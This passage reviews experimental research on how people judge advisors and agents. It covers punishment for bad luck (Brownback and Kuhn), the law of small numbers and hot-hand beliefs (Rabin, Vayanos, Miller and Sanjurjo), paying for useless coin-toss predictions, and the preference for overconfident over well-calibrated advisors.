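Once the principal knows how many numbers the agent bought, she can't learn anything more about his effort from the die. Principals responded to effort, taking away $0.36 less for each number the agent had bought. But they also took away $0.67 less when they won. A losing roll therefore increased the amount they took away by almost as much as if the agent had bought two fewer numbers.

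Brownback and Kuhn then hid the roll until the principal had decided on the punishment, so luck could no longer affect her decision. Effort seemed to matter more, with each number the agent bought reducing the punishment by $0.57 instead of $0.36. This 58% increase is uncertain (p = 0.08), and it is smaller than the doubling they report in their introduction.

Hiding the roll stopped working when principals could choose whether to look. Although they would learn the result at the end of the round anyway, about 90% looked early when it was free and 30% when it cost $0.25. Most don't seem to have worried that the roll would sway them, since only 32% later said they had avoided looking so as not to punish an agent who didn't deserve it. Principals with this choice also responded very little to effort, taking away $0.07 less for each number bought.

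Agents understood the bias better than principals did. When agents could choose whether the principal saw the roll, they revealed 85% of wins but only 46% of losses, and 64% were willing to pay to reveal a win. Revealing wins benefited agents, because principals who saw that they had won took about $0.44 less from them than principals whose win stayed hidden. Advisors who choose which results to advertise have a similar opportunity.

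### Judges with nothing at stake

Using an independent judge didn't stop agents from being punished for bad luck either. Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online who had no stake in the die roll and paid for any punishment out of their own $3.50. These outsiders took away $0.20 less for each number the agent had bought and $0.28 less after a win, so losing the roll cost the agent as much as having bought 1.4 fewer numbers. Disappointment can't explain this, because the outsiders hadn't lost anything. A dislike of inequality doesn't explain it well either, because the outsiders had less money than both players whatever the outcome and still paid to punish.

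Brownback and Kuhn think the bias survives because luck changes what people believe about the agent. They showed another 100 people single rounds of the game and asked them to guess how many numbers each agent bought on average over all 13 rounds. A guess within 0.1 of the truth could earn $1. Guesses were 0.16 numbers higher after a winning roll. The guessers had no reason to reward or punish anyone, so they seem to have really misjudged the agents.

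The mistake was small, though. Each number that guessers saw the agent buy raised their guess by 0.46, so a winning roll affected their beliefs about as much as buying another third of a number would. It affected the outsiders' punishments as much as buying another 1.4 numbers would. If people punish agents according to how generous they believe them to be, mistaken beliefs account for only about a quarter of the outsiders' bias. The rest may be closer to a feeling that somebody should be punished for a bad result.

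### Rewarding a financial agent

Students at Tilburg University played a game that was closer to financial advice. An agent divided a client's 100 points between a safe asset that earned nothing and a risky one. The risky asset gained 250% one time in three and lost everything otherwise, for an average gain of about 17%. The client saw how much the agent had put into each asset and could then give the agent up to 100 points of her own, worth one euro cent each. Pairs stayed together for five rounds, so clients had a reason to reward the strategies they wanted repeated.

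In 33 pairs, the client saw the result before choosing the reward. These clients gave 28.8 points on average after a success and 10.5 after a failure. In 34 other pairs, the client chose the reward before seeing the result. These clients gave 18.7 points on average when the investment later succeeded and 18.9 when it later failed.

Some clients might have just been sharing their winnings. A follow-up experiment removed this possibility by asking 297 people in the United States to imagine an adviser investing $10,000 for them. The adviser put either $1,500 or $8,500 into the risky asset. Participants rated their satisfaction with the decision and with the result in separate questions, which should have made it easy to distinguish between them. They still rated the same decision higher after a success than after a failure, whichever amount the adviser had invested.

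In a third experiment, in Heidelberg, clients told their agents how they wanted €10 invested, choosing from five strategies that ranged from very conservative to aggressive growth. After seeing the investment and its result, they sent a message saying how satisfied they were with the decision. Agents who didn't follow the client's wishes and won got an average satisfaction score of 1.1, where 0 is neutral, compared with 0.6 for agents who followed them and lost.

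### When the client can't see the decision

When an advisor's decision is hidden, a good result doesn't always reflect well on the advisor. Another set of experiments tested whether clients notice this. An advisor chose one of two gambles for a client, knowing which one the client had preferred earlier. Both gambles could pay from 0 to 40 points and averaged 20, but the safer one usually paid close to 20. The client then rated the advisor from 1 to 7. In two of the three experiments, the advisors with the best average ratings earned the most. The top advisor of twelve received €20 for this part of the session, and the bottom four received nothing.

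In one of these two experiments, the client saw only the result. A result between 16 and 24 suggested that the advisor had picked the safer gamble, and anything higher or lower suggested the riskier one:

| Result | More likely choice | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Below 16 | Riskier gamble | 2.47 |
| 16 to 24 | Safer gamble | 4.58 |
| Above 24 | Riskier gamble | 5.72 |

Clients who wanted the safer gamble rated advisors in almost the same way as clients who wanted the riskier one, even though a very high result should have made the cautious clients suspicious. They therefore gave their best ratings to advisors who had probably ignored their wishes. Some clients may have been rating the result itself, since the instructions said only that 1 was the worst rating and 7 the best, but the advisors' pay still depended on those ratings.

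Clients who could see the advisor's choice also paid attention to the result, and they were no more careful when their ratings affected pay. When ratings didn't affect pay, advisors who chose the client's preferred gamble scored 5.17 and the others scored 4.02. When ratings did affect pay, these scores were 4.72 and 4.34, while advisors with above-average results scored 5.47 and those with below-average results scored 3.69.

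### Splitting the credit between choice and luck

Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2021), in *By chance or by choice?*, asked people directly what they inferred about a hidden choice, and paid them for accuracy. In groups of three, a leader with 300 units chose between an investment that cost 250 and succeeded 75% of the time and one that cost 50 and succeeded 25% of the time. The group shared the return equally but the leader alone paid for the investment, so choosing the expensive one was a sign of generosity. The other members estimated the probability that the leader had chosen it, first without knowing the result and then for each possible result.

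A success is three times as likely with the expensive investment as with the cheap one. Under Bayes' rule, a member who starts out 50% sure that the expensive one was chosen should therefore become 75% sure after a success and 25% sure after a failure. Erkal and colleagues' estimates imply that the average member would move to about 70% and 26%. Members assigned roughly the right amount of blame for failure but too little credit for success.

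They also gave too little weight to their prior beliefs. A member who was 80% sure that the leader had been generous should still be 57% sure after a failure, but the estimates imply a drop to 48%. The estimates exclude about a quarter of the participants, who often updated in the wrong direction or never updated at all.

People who chose the cheap investment when it was their own turn to lead accounted for most of the missing credit. They may have assumed that other leaders were as selfish as they were. The pattern was similar but statistically weaker in a second experiment, in which the members never led a group.

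The online investment experiment had the opposite asymmetry, with successes raising ratings of the decision more than failures lowered them. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the investment clients said how satisfied they were, while Erkal and colleagues' participants estimated how someone had behaved. Together, the results give little support to a general rule that people overreact to good results, or to bad ones. Neither experiment measured judgments of skill.

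Erkal and colleagues' participants came much closer to Bayes' rule than the clients who rated advisors on hidden gambles. Being paid for accurate beliefs may have helped. They also had an easier problem, because a good result was always evidence of the better choice for the group. Someone who simply assumed that good results come from good choices would have adjusted their beliefs in the right direction.

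### The case for judging by results

There is a reasonable argument for blaming people for bad luck. University of Melbourne's *Why Blame?* summarises an experiment in which agents chose between a safe asset and a lottery on behalf of other people. Those people blamed agents for the lottery's result even when the agents had chosen the safe asset. Outside the laboratory, this can make sense. If a risky venture pays $30 rather than $0, it was probably more promising than it first looked, so an agent who passed it up may not have investigated it properly. Agents who expect to be blamed have more reason to investigate. The summary concludes that good behaviour may sometimes require us to "hold others responsible for events that we know they cannot control."

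This argument is strongest when results reveal something about a hidden decision. Results revealed nothing about a hidden decision in Baron and Hershey's roulette gambles, Brownback and Kuhn's basic game or the Tilburg experiment, provided that participants believed what the experimenters told them. They did in the experiment with hidden gambles, but cautious clients rewarded the wrong advisors.

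When a principal can see an agent's effort, rewarding the effort itself motivates the agent better than rewarding results, because luck weakens the incentive. Judging by results can even reduce effort. In Brownback and Kuhn's data, agents who had bought fewer than four numbers bought 0.12 more in the next round for each dollar of punishment, but agents who had bought all four and were punished anyway bought 0.19 fewer. In an experiment where clients rated advisors on visible gambles, the experimenters also showed some clients how other clients' gambles had turned out. This made ratings depend even more on results, and the share of advisors who chose the client's preferred gamble fell from 76% to 57%. Part of that fall seems to have come from the change in ratings.

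Motivation can't explain the paid guesses about agents' average purchases either, because those guesses had no effect on the agents. The better explanation is that people usually can't see how hard someone worked or how well they reasoned, so they get into the habit of judging by results and keep doing it even when effort and reasoning are visible. When a client can't see what her advisor is doing, paying partly for results may still be her best option.

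### From one rating to several years

These experiments can't show how a client would judge an advisor over several years. Most of the judges rated one decision at a time, and they usually knew the exact odds. The decision makers mostly differed in how generous they were or how much risk they took, so the judges had little skill to look for. The Tilburg pairs stayed together, but only for five rounds.

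A bias that distorts every rating might not matter much over a long record. Suppose a client gives each advisor a point for every success and takes one away for every failure, whatever the quality of the advice. After hundreds of similar, independent calls, good and bad luck would mostly cancel out, and she would rank her advisors about right. But if she fires an advisor after an early loss, there are too few calls for luck to even out. Her mistakes therefore depend on how she combines a series of results and how soon she gives up, which researchers can't measure from a single rating.

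## Experiments on short records, streaks and recent results

People often read too much into an advisor's short record, and economists have offered two explanations. One is that people expect luck to even out quickly, so they too readily credit a run of good results to skill. The other is that people can tell whether a result is evidence for or against skill, but not how strong that evidence is.

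### The law of small numbers

The "law of small numbers" is the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's name for the mistaken belief that a small sample will closely resemble the population it comes from. Rabin (2000), in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, reviews the evidence for it. In one study, undergraduates judged which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, recorded more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. The answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more. Only 22% of the students chose it, while 56% thought the two would have about the same number.

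This belief leads to the gambler's fallacy, the expectation that a run of random results is due to reverse. In an experiment at the University of Pittsburgh, which Rabin also describes, students followed a series of flips of a coin with a red side and a black side. After four reds in a row, they could take 70 points for certain or gamble for 100 points on the next flip. Of the students who needed red to win, 24 of 29 took the certain points, compared with 8 of 30 who needed black. The gap was smaller among other students who had a 24-minute break before that flip: 18 of 32 who needed red took the certain points, compared with 13 of 29 who needed black. They seemed to think the streak was more likely to continue after a break. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) found further support for the law of small numbers in experiments with money at stake.

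Rabin (2002) shows how the same belief can make people see skill that isn't there. In his model, a client treats an analyst's good and bad years as balls drawn from a small urn. Each year uses up a ball, and the urn refills after every second draw. Suppose the urn holds four balls, and analysts come in three equally common types, who succeed in a quarter, half or three quarters of years. An average analyst's urn holds two good years and two bad ones. After one good year, only one of the three remaining balls is good, so the client thinks an average analyst has only a one in three chance of a second good year.

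Now the client sees an analyst have two good years in a row. She thinks that a bad analyst couldn't have done it, that an average one had a 1 in 6 chance, and that a good one had a 1 in 2 chance. She is therefore 75% sure that the analyst is good, when she should be 64% sure. The example also gives her forecasts for the following year:

| Good years so far | Correct chance of another | Client's estimate |
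|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 44% |
| 2 | 64% | 69% |

After one good year, the observer in Rabin's model expects the analyst's luck to turn, but after two she expects too much of him. The switch is abrupt because of the rule for refilling the urn, which Rabin admits is highly artificial.

Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, reach a similar result without an urn. In their model, a fund's return in each period is the ability of its managers plus luck. Luck is really independent from one period to the next, but the investor believes that

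luck now = fresh luck − a × (last period's luck + d × the luck before that + d² × the luck before that + …)

where a measures how strongly he expects luck to reverse and d, which is below 1, measures how much older luck still matters to him.

Suppose the managers are in fact equally able. The investor doesn't know this, but he knows that managers usually stay for more than one period. A run of good returns surprises him because he thinks the luck should have turned, so he concludes that better managers have probably joined the fund. His expectation of a reversal fades quickly, while his belief in the better managers lasts longer. He therefore expects a short streak to end, but has a hot-hand belief that a long one will continue. In a numerical example where no manager adds anything to returns, he ends up thinking that managers one standard deviation above average beat those one standard deviation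 below by 7.3% a year.

An investor can make the same mistake by looking at many analysts briefly. If all analysts are average, a quarter of them will have two good years in a row by luck. The client with the four-ball urns expects only a sixth of them to do so, so she concludes from the extra successes that some analysts are talented. Rabin thinks this could explain why people pay for financial expertise that doesn't exist.

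Hiring and firing can make these misjudgments worse. Rabin considers an investor who employs one analyst at a time and sees only the current analyst's results. She keeps an analyst who starts well until she learns that he is average, but she drops one who starts badly before she can learn that he is average too. Since she corrects only her overestimates, she comes to underrate analysts in general. If she starts out believing that analysts differ widely, she may also switch so often that she never learns that they don't.

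In Rabin's model, even a very long record may not help a client recognize a good analyst. An analyst who succeeds in three quarters of years will sometimes have two bad years in a row. The client thinks this can't happen to a good analyst, because she imagines his results as draws without replacement from an urn with only one bad year in it. She therefore decides that he must be average, whatever his overall success rate. She would avoid this error if she saw only the totals and not the order of the results.

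### Weak and strong evidence

In Rabin's model, a client draws the right conclusion about an analyst's skill from one result and goes wrong only after a second. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, give a reason why she might misjudge even the first. They assume that people know whether evidence should raise or lower their estimate but have only a rough idea of how much. Because people are partly aware of this, they adjust their idea of the evidence's strength toward a moderate level, and so overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

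Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people online a card from one of two decks. One deck had more diamonds than spades, and the other had the reverse. Participants knew the make-up of both decks and that each was equally likely, and they estimated the chance that the card came from each deck. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the exact answer hard to work out. Nearly everyone adjusted their estimates in the right direction. But they treated the cards that gave the weakest evidence as more than twice as informative as they were, and the cards that gave the strongest evidence as only about two thirds as informative as they were.

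The strength of evidence, S, is the size of the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. On average, participants behaved as if it were

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

Participants overreacted to cards that pointed to the right deck less than 64% of the time and underreacted to cards that did so more often. Earlier experiments of this kind with a single card or ball had never used one that was right less than 60% of the time, which helps explain why researchers had mostly reported that people react too little to evidence.

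The evidence from a single call by an advisor is usually far below the switching point, where people stop overreacting. In the earlier pool, where 10% of advisors are right 60% of the time, one correct call has a strength of 0.18, and the formula predicts that people treat it as 0.24. Three correct calls in a row fall just short of the switching point.

The comparison between a skilled advisor and a guesser is closer to another version of the experiment, in which one deck had about as many spades as diamonds and the other was lopsided. This problem is harder, and the bias was larger, with 0.84 and 0.56 in place of the formula's two numbers. Applying both versions to the pool gives the following chances that an advisor is skilled:

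| Record | Correct chance of skill | Implied by the main version | Implied by the lopsided version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hit | 11.8% | 12.4% | 13.3% |
| 1 miss | 8.2% | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| 60 hits in 100 calls, seen as one total | 45% | 33% | 28% |

The mistake on any one call is small, but the mistakes could add up. If the client revised her estimate after every call and overreacted each time, the same 60 hits in 100 would leave her at least 74% sure that the advisor is skilled. So she might trust the record too much if she saw it one call at a time, and too little if she saw only the total.

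These figures apply the formula well outside the conditions of the experiments, where participants knew the exact odds and never started from a chance as low as 10%. However, the pattern also appeared when they started from a quarter or a third. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react less to several cards than to one card with the same total strength, so 74% may be too high.

The pattern also seems to hold outside experiments with card decks. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, which are much stronger evidence. Augenblick and colleagues also found the pattern in the prices of sports bets and stock options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, but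 this excess movement disappeared or reversed near the end.

An older experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, which Rabin summarises, fits this pattern fairly well. Business students traded assets whose value depended on which of two urns had produced three balls. One urn had twice as many red balls as black, and the other had the reverse. The students were too confident when the sample was split two to one, and remained so through fifty rounds. They weren't significantly overconfident when all three balls were the same colour, which is much stronger evidence of which urn was used. Every student had taken a statistics course, so ignorance of probability probably wasn't the reason for the overconfidence.

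### Paying for predictions of a coin toss

People who know that a coin is fair should have no use for predictions of its flips. In Rabin and Vayanos's model, they would expect any streak to reverse, however long it became, and wouldn't come to believe that a predictor was skilled. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014) tested this in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?* with 378 students, 177 in Thailand and 201 in Singapore.

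The students bet on five coin flips. To show that the flips weren't rigged, the experimenters used coins supplied by the students, changed the coin after the second and fourth flips, and had a different volunteer make each flip. Students started with 100 tokens in Thailand and 300 in Singapore, and had to bet at least 10 each round. A correct bet paid double and a wrong one paid nothing.

Each student also had five sealed, numbered envelopes, each containing a prediction for one flip. Before betting on a flip, a student could pay 10 tokens to open its envelope. Those who didn't pay could open it free after the flip, so nearly everyone saw how the predictions turned out. The experimenters didn't say who had made the predictions or how.

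The experimenters split the predictions between heads and tails so that some students would see a perfect record however the coin landed. About half the students saw a correct first prediction, about a quarter saw two correct predictions in a row, and 23 of the 378 saw four. Fraudsters use the same method when they send different predictions to many strangers and then keep writing only to those who received correct ones. The magician Derren Brown used it on British television in 2008 to give one person six winning horse-racing tips in a row.

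Fifty-five students bought the first prediction, before they had seen any results. Powdthavee and Riyanto analysed them separately, because they may have believed from the start that someone could predict the coin. This left 323 students who had seen no reason to pay. Many changed their minds after a streak:

| Record of the envelopes so far | Students who saw it | Share who bought the next prediction |
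|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | 160 | 9% |
| 2 correct | 81 | 17% |
| 3 correct | 42 | 31% |
| 4 correct | 22 | 45% |

The last figure is 10 of 22 students, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. The paper's main text gives the figure as 43%. The upward trend is clearer than any single figure. Among students whose envelopes had a mixed record, only about 1% to 4% bought.

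Between 72% and 89% of buyers, depending on the round, bet on the outcome predicted in the envelope. In the last three rounds, buyers also bet roughly a third to two thirds more than non-buyers, although the gap in the fourth round could have been due to chance. Students who did better on a probability test weren't significantly less likely to be swayed by a streak.

The same students showed the gambler's fallacy about the coin itself. After a streak of heads, they were about 30 percentage points less likely to bet on heads. They expected the coin's streak to end, but many came to expect the predictions in the envelopes to keep being right, although both streaks were pure luck. Powdthavee and Riyanto cite an earlier experiment by Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer with a similar result, in which people expected a roulette wheel's results to reverse but their own success or failure at predicting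 them to continue.

The buyers may not have been foolish. Students may have wondered why the envelopes were there if they were useless. Suppose a student thought there was a 1% chance that some trick made the envelopes always right. Four correct predictions are 16 times as likely with such a trick as without it, so the chance of a trick would rise to about 14%. Following the envelope would then be worth its 10-token price to anyone who planned to bet more than about 72 tokens. After only one correct prediction, the bet would have to be over 500 tokens, and nobody started with that much.

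Some students whose envelopes were consistently wrong may have reasoned in a similar way, since an envelope that was always wrong would be as useful as one that was always right. After four wrong predictions, 17% of students bought the fifth, and they tended to bet against it.

Powdthavee and Riyanto accept that they can't rule out that students suspected a trick, but they asked the Singapore students why they had bought. Students who had seen four correct predictions mostly mentioned the envelopes' past accuracy and not a trick. Past accuracy would also be the evidence for a trick, so these answers don't settle the matter. Some students who paid just before their streak ended were harder on themselves, and one wrote "I am stupid to buy it." Buyers who then lost their bet were much less likely to buy again in the last two rounds. In a 2024 follow-up, participants were told how the predictions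 had come about.

An earlier experiment by Jürgen Huber, Michael Kirchler and Thomas Stöckl, published in 2010, was closer to ordinary investing. As Powdthavee and Riyanto describe it, participants chose between a safe investment and a risky one that paid off like a coin toss. They could make the risky investment themselves or pay an "expert", whose choices were random, to make it for them. Participants who used experts tended to pick ones who had been successful, while those who chose for themselves tended to bet against the latest streak.

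Powdthavee and Riyanto criticise this experiment on several grounds. A computer flipped the coin, so participants might have suspected that the outcomes were predictable. Calling the task an investment could have suggested that skill mattered. Participants paid an extra fee when they first hired an expert but not when they kept the same one, which gave them a reason to stay. They couldn't vary the size of their bets, so the experiment couldn't measure how much they trusted the expert. And when they invested for themselves, they didn't find out whether the expert would have been right.

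The fee is a good reason to doubt that people stayed with an expert because they had faith in him. But it can't explain why they picked a successful expert in the first place, since every new expert cost extra. The investment setting is also partly a strength, because a real client doesn't know for certain that an advisor is guessing, and the people in Huber's experiment may have been similarly unsure. The coin experiment shows that a streak can persuade some people even when they have very good reason to think skill is impossible.

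### How much the latest results count

In these experiments, people who wanted to bet on a streak had only a few results to go on. Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013), in *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, studied how people judged longer records. Each of 25 volunteers lay in a brain scanner and watched four people and four algorithms predict whether an imaginary asset would rise or fall. Before each prediction, the volunteer bet $1 on whether it would be right or wrong. On other trials, volunteers made the predictions themselves.

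Each person or algorithm had a fixed chance of being right, from 30% to 70%, which the volunteers had to discover. The only real difference between people and algorithms was the picture on the screen, a face for a person and an abstract pattern for an algorithm. The experimenters generated both sets of predictions in the same way, though a real person entered the human ones beforehand.

Boorman and colleagues measured how a predictor's last five results affected the next bet. Volunteers were more likely to bet on a predictor after correct calls, and the latest calls had the most influence. Because each predictor's chance of being right was fixed, the best strategy was to weigh all past results equally.

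This recency weighting may have been mild. In the model that best fitted the bets, each predictor's ability was constant. It fitted better than reinforcement-learning models, which usually give older results less weight. The volunteers also didn't know that abilities were fixed, so favouring recent results was a sensible precaution.

The volunteers departed more clearly from the best strategy by judging predictions before seeing the results. They raised their opinion of a predictor who agreed with their own view of the asset, then revised it again when the result came in, even though only the result carried any information about these predictors. But the volunteers might reasonably have assumed that the predictors were also studying the asset, in which case a sensible-looking prediction would have been a sign of skill.

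Volunteers gave people and algorithms similar credit overall, but Boorman and colleagues found a difference when they separated calls the volunteer had probably agreed with from the rest. People got substantial credit for a correct call if the volunteer agreed with it, but hardly any if the volunteer disagreed. For algorithms, agreement made little difference to the credit for a correct call.

Volunteers were also harder on algorithms for some mistakes, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. According to the abstract, volunteers penalised algorithms more than people for wrong calls the volunteers had agreed with, but according to part of the results section, the extra penalty fell on wrong calls they had disagreed with. There were only 25 volunteers, and their agreement was inferred from a model instead of asked about, so these comparisons need larger tests. Later experimenters have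 presented identical sequences of predictions as coming from AI, humans or dice.

Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported in 2000 that people form opinions of advisors quickly and that an advisor can lose a good reputation more easily than build one. They measured how much weight people gave to advice and, in one study, how much people would pay for it.

Some of this unevenness makes sense. In the earlier pool, where skilled advisors are right 60% of the time, a miss is about 1.2 times as strong as a hit as evidence, measured on the logarithmic scale. If skilled advisors were right 90% of the time, a miss would be 2.7 times as strong. So a single mistake should badly damage an advisor's reputation in a field where experts are rarely wrong, but count for only slightly more than a success in a noisy one. A client who judges advisors in a noisy field as if experts there were rarely wrong will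 fire too many skilled ones.

### When recent results deserve extra weight

An advisor's skill may well change. Fund managers leave, a method that worked in one kind of market may fail in another, and a developer can update an AI advisor. In Rabin and Vayanos's model, the right weight for each past result depends on how much ability carries over from one period to the next. If outcomes are very noisy and 99% of an advisor's edge over the average carries over from call to call, each result should get roughly 99% as much weight as the one after it, so the fifth most recent should get about 96% as much as the latest. If only 80% carries over, the fifth most recent should get about 41% as much.

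Discounting old results also leaves the client with less evidence. If a result's weight falls by 20% with each later call, even an endless record provides only as much evidence as about nine equally weighted calls, far fewer than the 150 or so needed to tell an advisor who is right 60% of the time from a guesser. If the weight falls by 1%, the record provides as much evidence as about 199 calls. A client with good reason to concentrate on recent results therefore has equally good reason to be unsure of what they show, so the view that only recent form matters doesn't justify confidently firing an advisor after three bad months.

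People may also exaggerate how fast skill changes. In Rabin and Vayanos's model, an investor who expects luck to reverse sees more streaks than he thinks chance could produce, so he infers that ability is less stable than it is. When ability does change over time, he tends to underreact to short streaks and overreact to longer ones. He tends to underreact again to very long streaks because he thinks the older results are out of date.

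Belief in streaks isn't always a mistake, though. For decades, the standard example of a false hot-hand belief was that basketball players are more likely to score after several hits. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies?*, found a statistical bias in this research, and correcting it reverses the conclusions of prominent studies.

Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show the bias. For each of the eight possible sequences, one can calculate the share of flips right after a head that are also heads. Two sequences have no flip after a head. The shares in the other six are 0, 0, 0, ½, 1 and 1, which average 42% rather than 50%. So in short records of pure chance, hits seem to follow hits less often than they really do. A player who scores equally often after hits and after misses in a short record is therefore probably better after hits, and researchers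 who took equal rates as proof that streaks are meaningless missed real hot hands.

Someone who watches many short runs of coin flips and works out, for each run, how often a head follows a head will get an average below half, and may conclude that the coin tends to reverse. As Miller and Sanjurjo point out, this suggests why experience doesn't correct the gambler's fallacy. It doesn't show that clients are right about hot hands in advisors, whose calls may be months apart and whose outcomes depend on much besides their form.

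## Experiments on confidence, fluency and agreement

Clients often have to choose an advisor before there are enough results to judge the advisor's expertise, and some never find out how earlier advice turned out. They then rely on other cues, such as how confident the advisor sounds, how easy the advice is to understand and whether it matches what they already think.

### The confidence heuristic

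People use the confidence heuristic when they take an advisor's expressed certainty as a sign of knowledge. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) tested this heuristic in three experiments with college students. Each student compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisors assessed 24 stocks and predicted the same number correctly. Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident advisor.

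Those students were choosing the worse forecaster. Suppose both advisors pick the right direction for 17 of the 24 stocks, but one always gives that direction a 70% chance and the other always gives it 95%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.207 and 0.265. The overconfident advisor would do better by saying 50% every time, for a score of 0.25.

The students also thought the overconfident advisor knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence affected how many correct calls they thought he had made. So a client who relies on a general impression of an advisor's record may be mistaking some of the advisor's confidence for accuracy.

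Judging expertise by confidence works reasonably well when advisors honestly report how sure they are, since people who know more are often surer, but it works badly when advisors profit from sounding sure. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which advisors tried to sell their advice. The advisors were overconfident even when each was paired with a single customer, and their overconfidence helped them sell. Competition between advisors made them more overconfident.

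Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes an experiment by Moore in which people guessed weights and could buy advice. Before paying, buyers could see how confident each advisor was, but not the advisor's answer. The more confident advisors found more buyers from the start, and the advisors' answers became more precise as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse one advisor's advice. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but the advisors' confidence influenced them more than past errors did.

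### When confident people turn out to be wrong

Experiments with courtroom witnesses suggest that overconfidence can backfire. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error hurt witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about it. In one of their experiments, described in *The Psychologist*, participants heard from two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

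In later experiments with two opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. They think people assume confidence is a valid cue until they learn how well a particular person's confidence matches that person's accuracy. People seem to develop this skill after early childhood. In the experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six used both confidence and accuracy to judge informants, but only adults marked informants down for poor calibration.

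Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, studied when people make this correction. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant had a fictional advisor who named a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to be right. Some advisors claimed to be about 95% sure and others about 30%. On the first five photographs, the advisor was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. At the end they rated the advisor's credibility:

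| Advisor's first five answers | About 95% sure | About 30% sure |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| All wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped accurate advisors and hurt inaccurate ones. How far participants moved their estimates toward the advice depended mainly on the advisor's accuracy, and confidence had no clear effect on it.

A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants got feedback on the advisor's accuracy. Without feedback, they rated confident advisors as more credible than unconfident ones (3.54 against 3.20). On average, they moved their answers 93% of the way to a confident advisor's answer, compared with 60% for an unconfident one. The advisor's accuracy made no difference to these participants because they had no way to check it.

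Other participants could buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket, and a perfect estimate earned two. Of those with an unconfident advisor, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one, although both kinds of advisor were wrong equally often. Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way to a confident advisor's answer and 42% of the way to an unconfident one's. Confident and unconfident advisors were equally persuasive to those who did buy it, but these participants may have been more careful people to begin with.

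### Why noise weakens the correction

The errors in these experiments were hard to excuse. In one, a witness was wrong about what she was doing on the day of the accident, which she ought to have known. Sah and colleagues' inaccurate advisors missed the true weight by two to four ranges, five times in a row. An advisor who really had a 95% chance of being right each time would be wrong five times in a row about three times in ten million.

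Market forecasts rarely fail so clearly. Suppose a stock has a 60% chance of beating the market, and one advisor puts the chance at 60% while another puts it at 90%. If the stock doesn't beat the market, a client who records only hits and misses will record a miss for both. If the two advisors always favour the same side, their records will stay identical.

A client who writes down the probabilities can eventually tell the advisors apart, but the overconfident one will often look better at first. If every call is like this one, the overconfident advisor has a 60% chance of having the better Brier score after one call. That chance falls to 34% after five calls, 17% after ten and 5% after twenty.

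Milder exaggeration takes longer to expose. In the example, where the overconfident advisor says 90% and the true chance is 60%, about ten calls would typically produce a record that is 20 times as likely under the true chance as under the advisor's claim. If the advisor said 70% and the true chance were 55%, equally strong evidence would take about 60 calls. Until then, the advisor can blame each miss on bad luck, and sometimes that will be true.

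Sah and colleagues suspect that Tenney's participants found it easier to compare confidence with accuracy than Price and Stone's students did. One witness's mistake is much easier to take in than the probabilities and outcomes of the 24 stocks in Price and Stone's study. This difference may help explain why the students preferred the overconfident advisor even though he made no more correct predictions.

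### Uncertain advice and uncertain advisors

An honest advisor in a noisy field has to admit uncertainty, and the wording seems to matter a great deal. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events such as sports results. In examples from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), participants thought less of advisors who began a prediction that the Chicago Cubs would win with "I am not sure," but not of those who gave the Cubs a 57% chance, called them "more likely" to win or predicted a range of scores. The one exception was "probably", which participants disliked when the advisor otherwise seemed confident.

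When participants had to choose between two advisors, most preferred the uncertain advice. In one comparison, 82% chose the second advisor when he gave an approximate chance and the first made a flat prediction. Only 16% chose him when the roles were reversed.

It is sensible to treat these statements differently, because an advisor who is "not sure" may know very little, while one who says 57% may know a lot about a game that is close. Sports fans also know that upsets are common, so a plain statement that one team will win isn't very believable.

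Price and Stone's students preferred extreme probabilities to moderate ones, and Gaertig and Simmons's participants preferred probabilities to flat predictions. These findings are compatible because both of Price and Stone's advisors gave probabilities. An advisor could therefore satisfy both groups by giving a precise probability that was too high.

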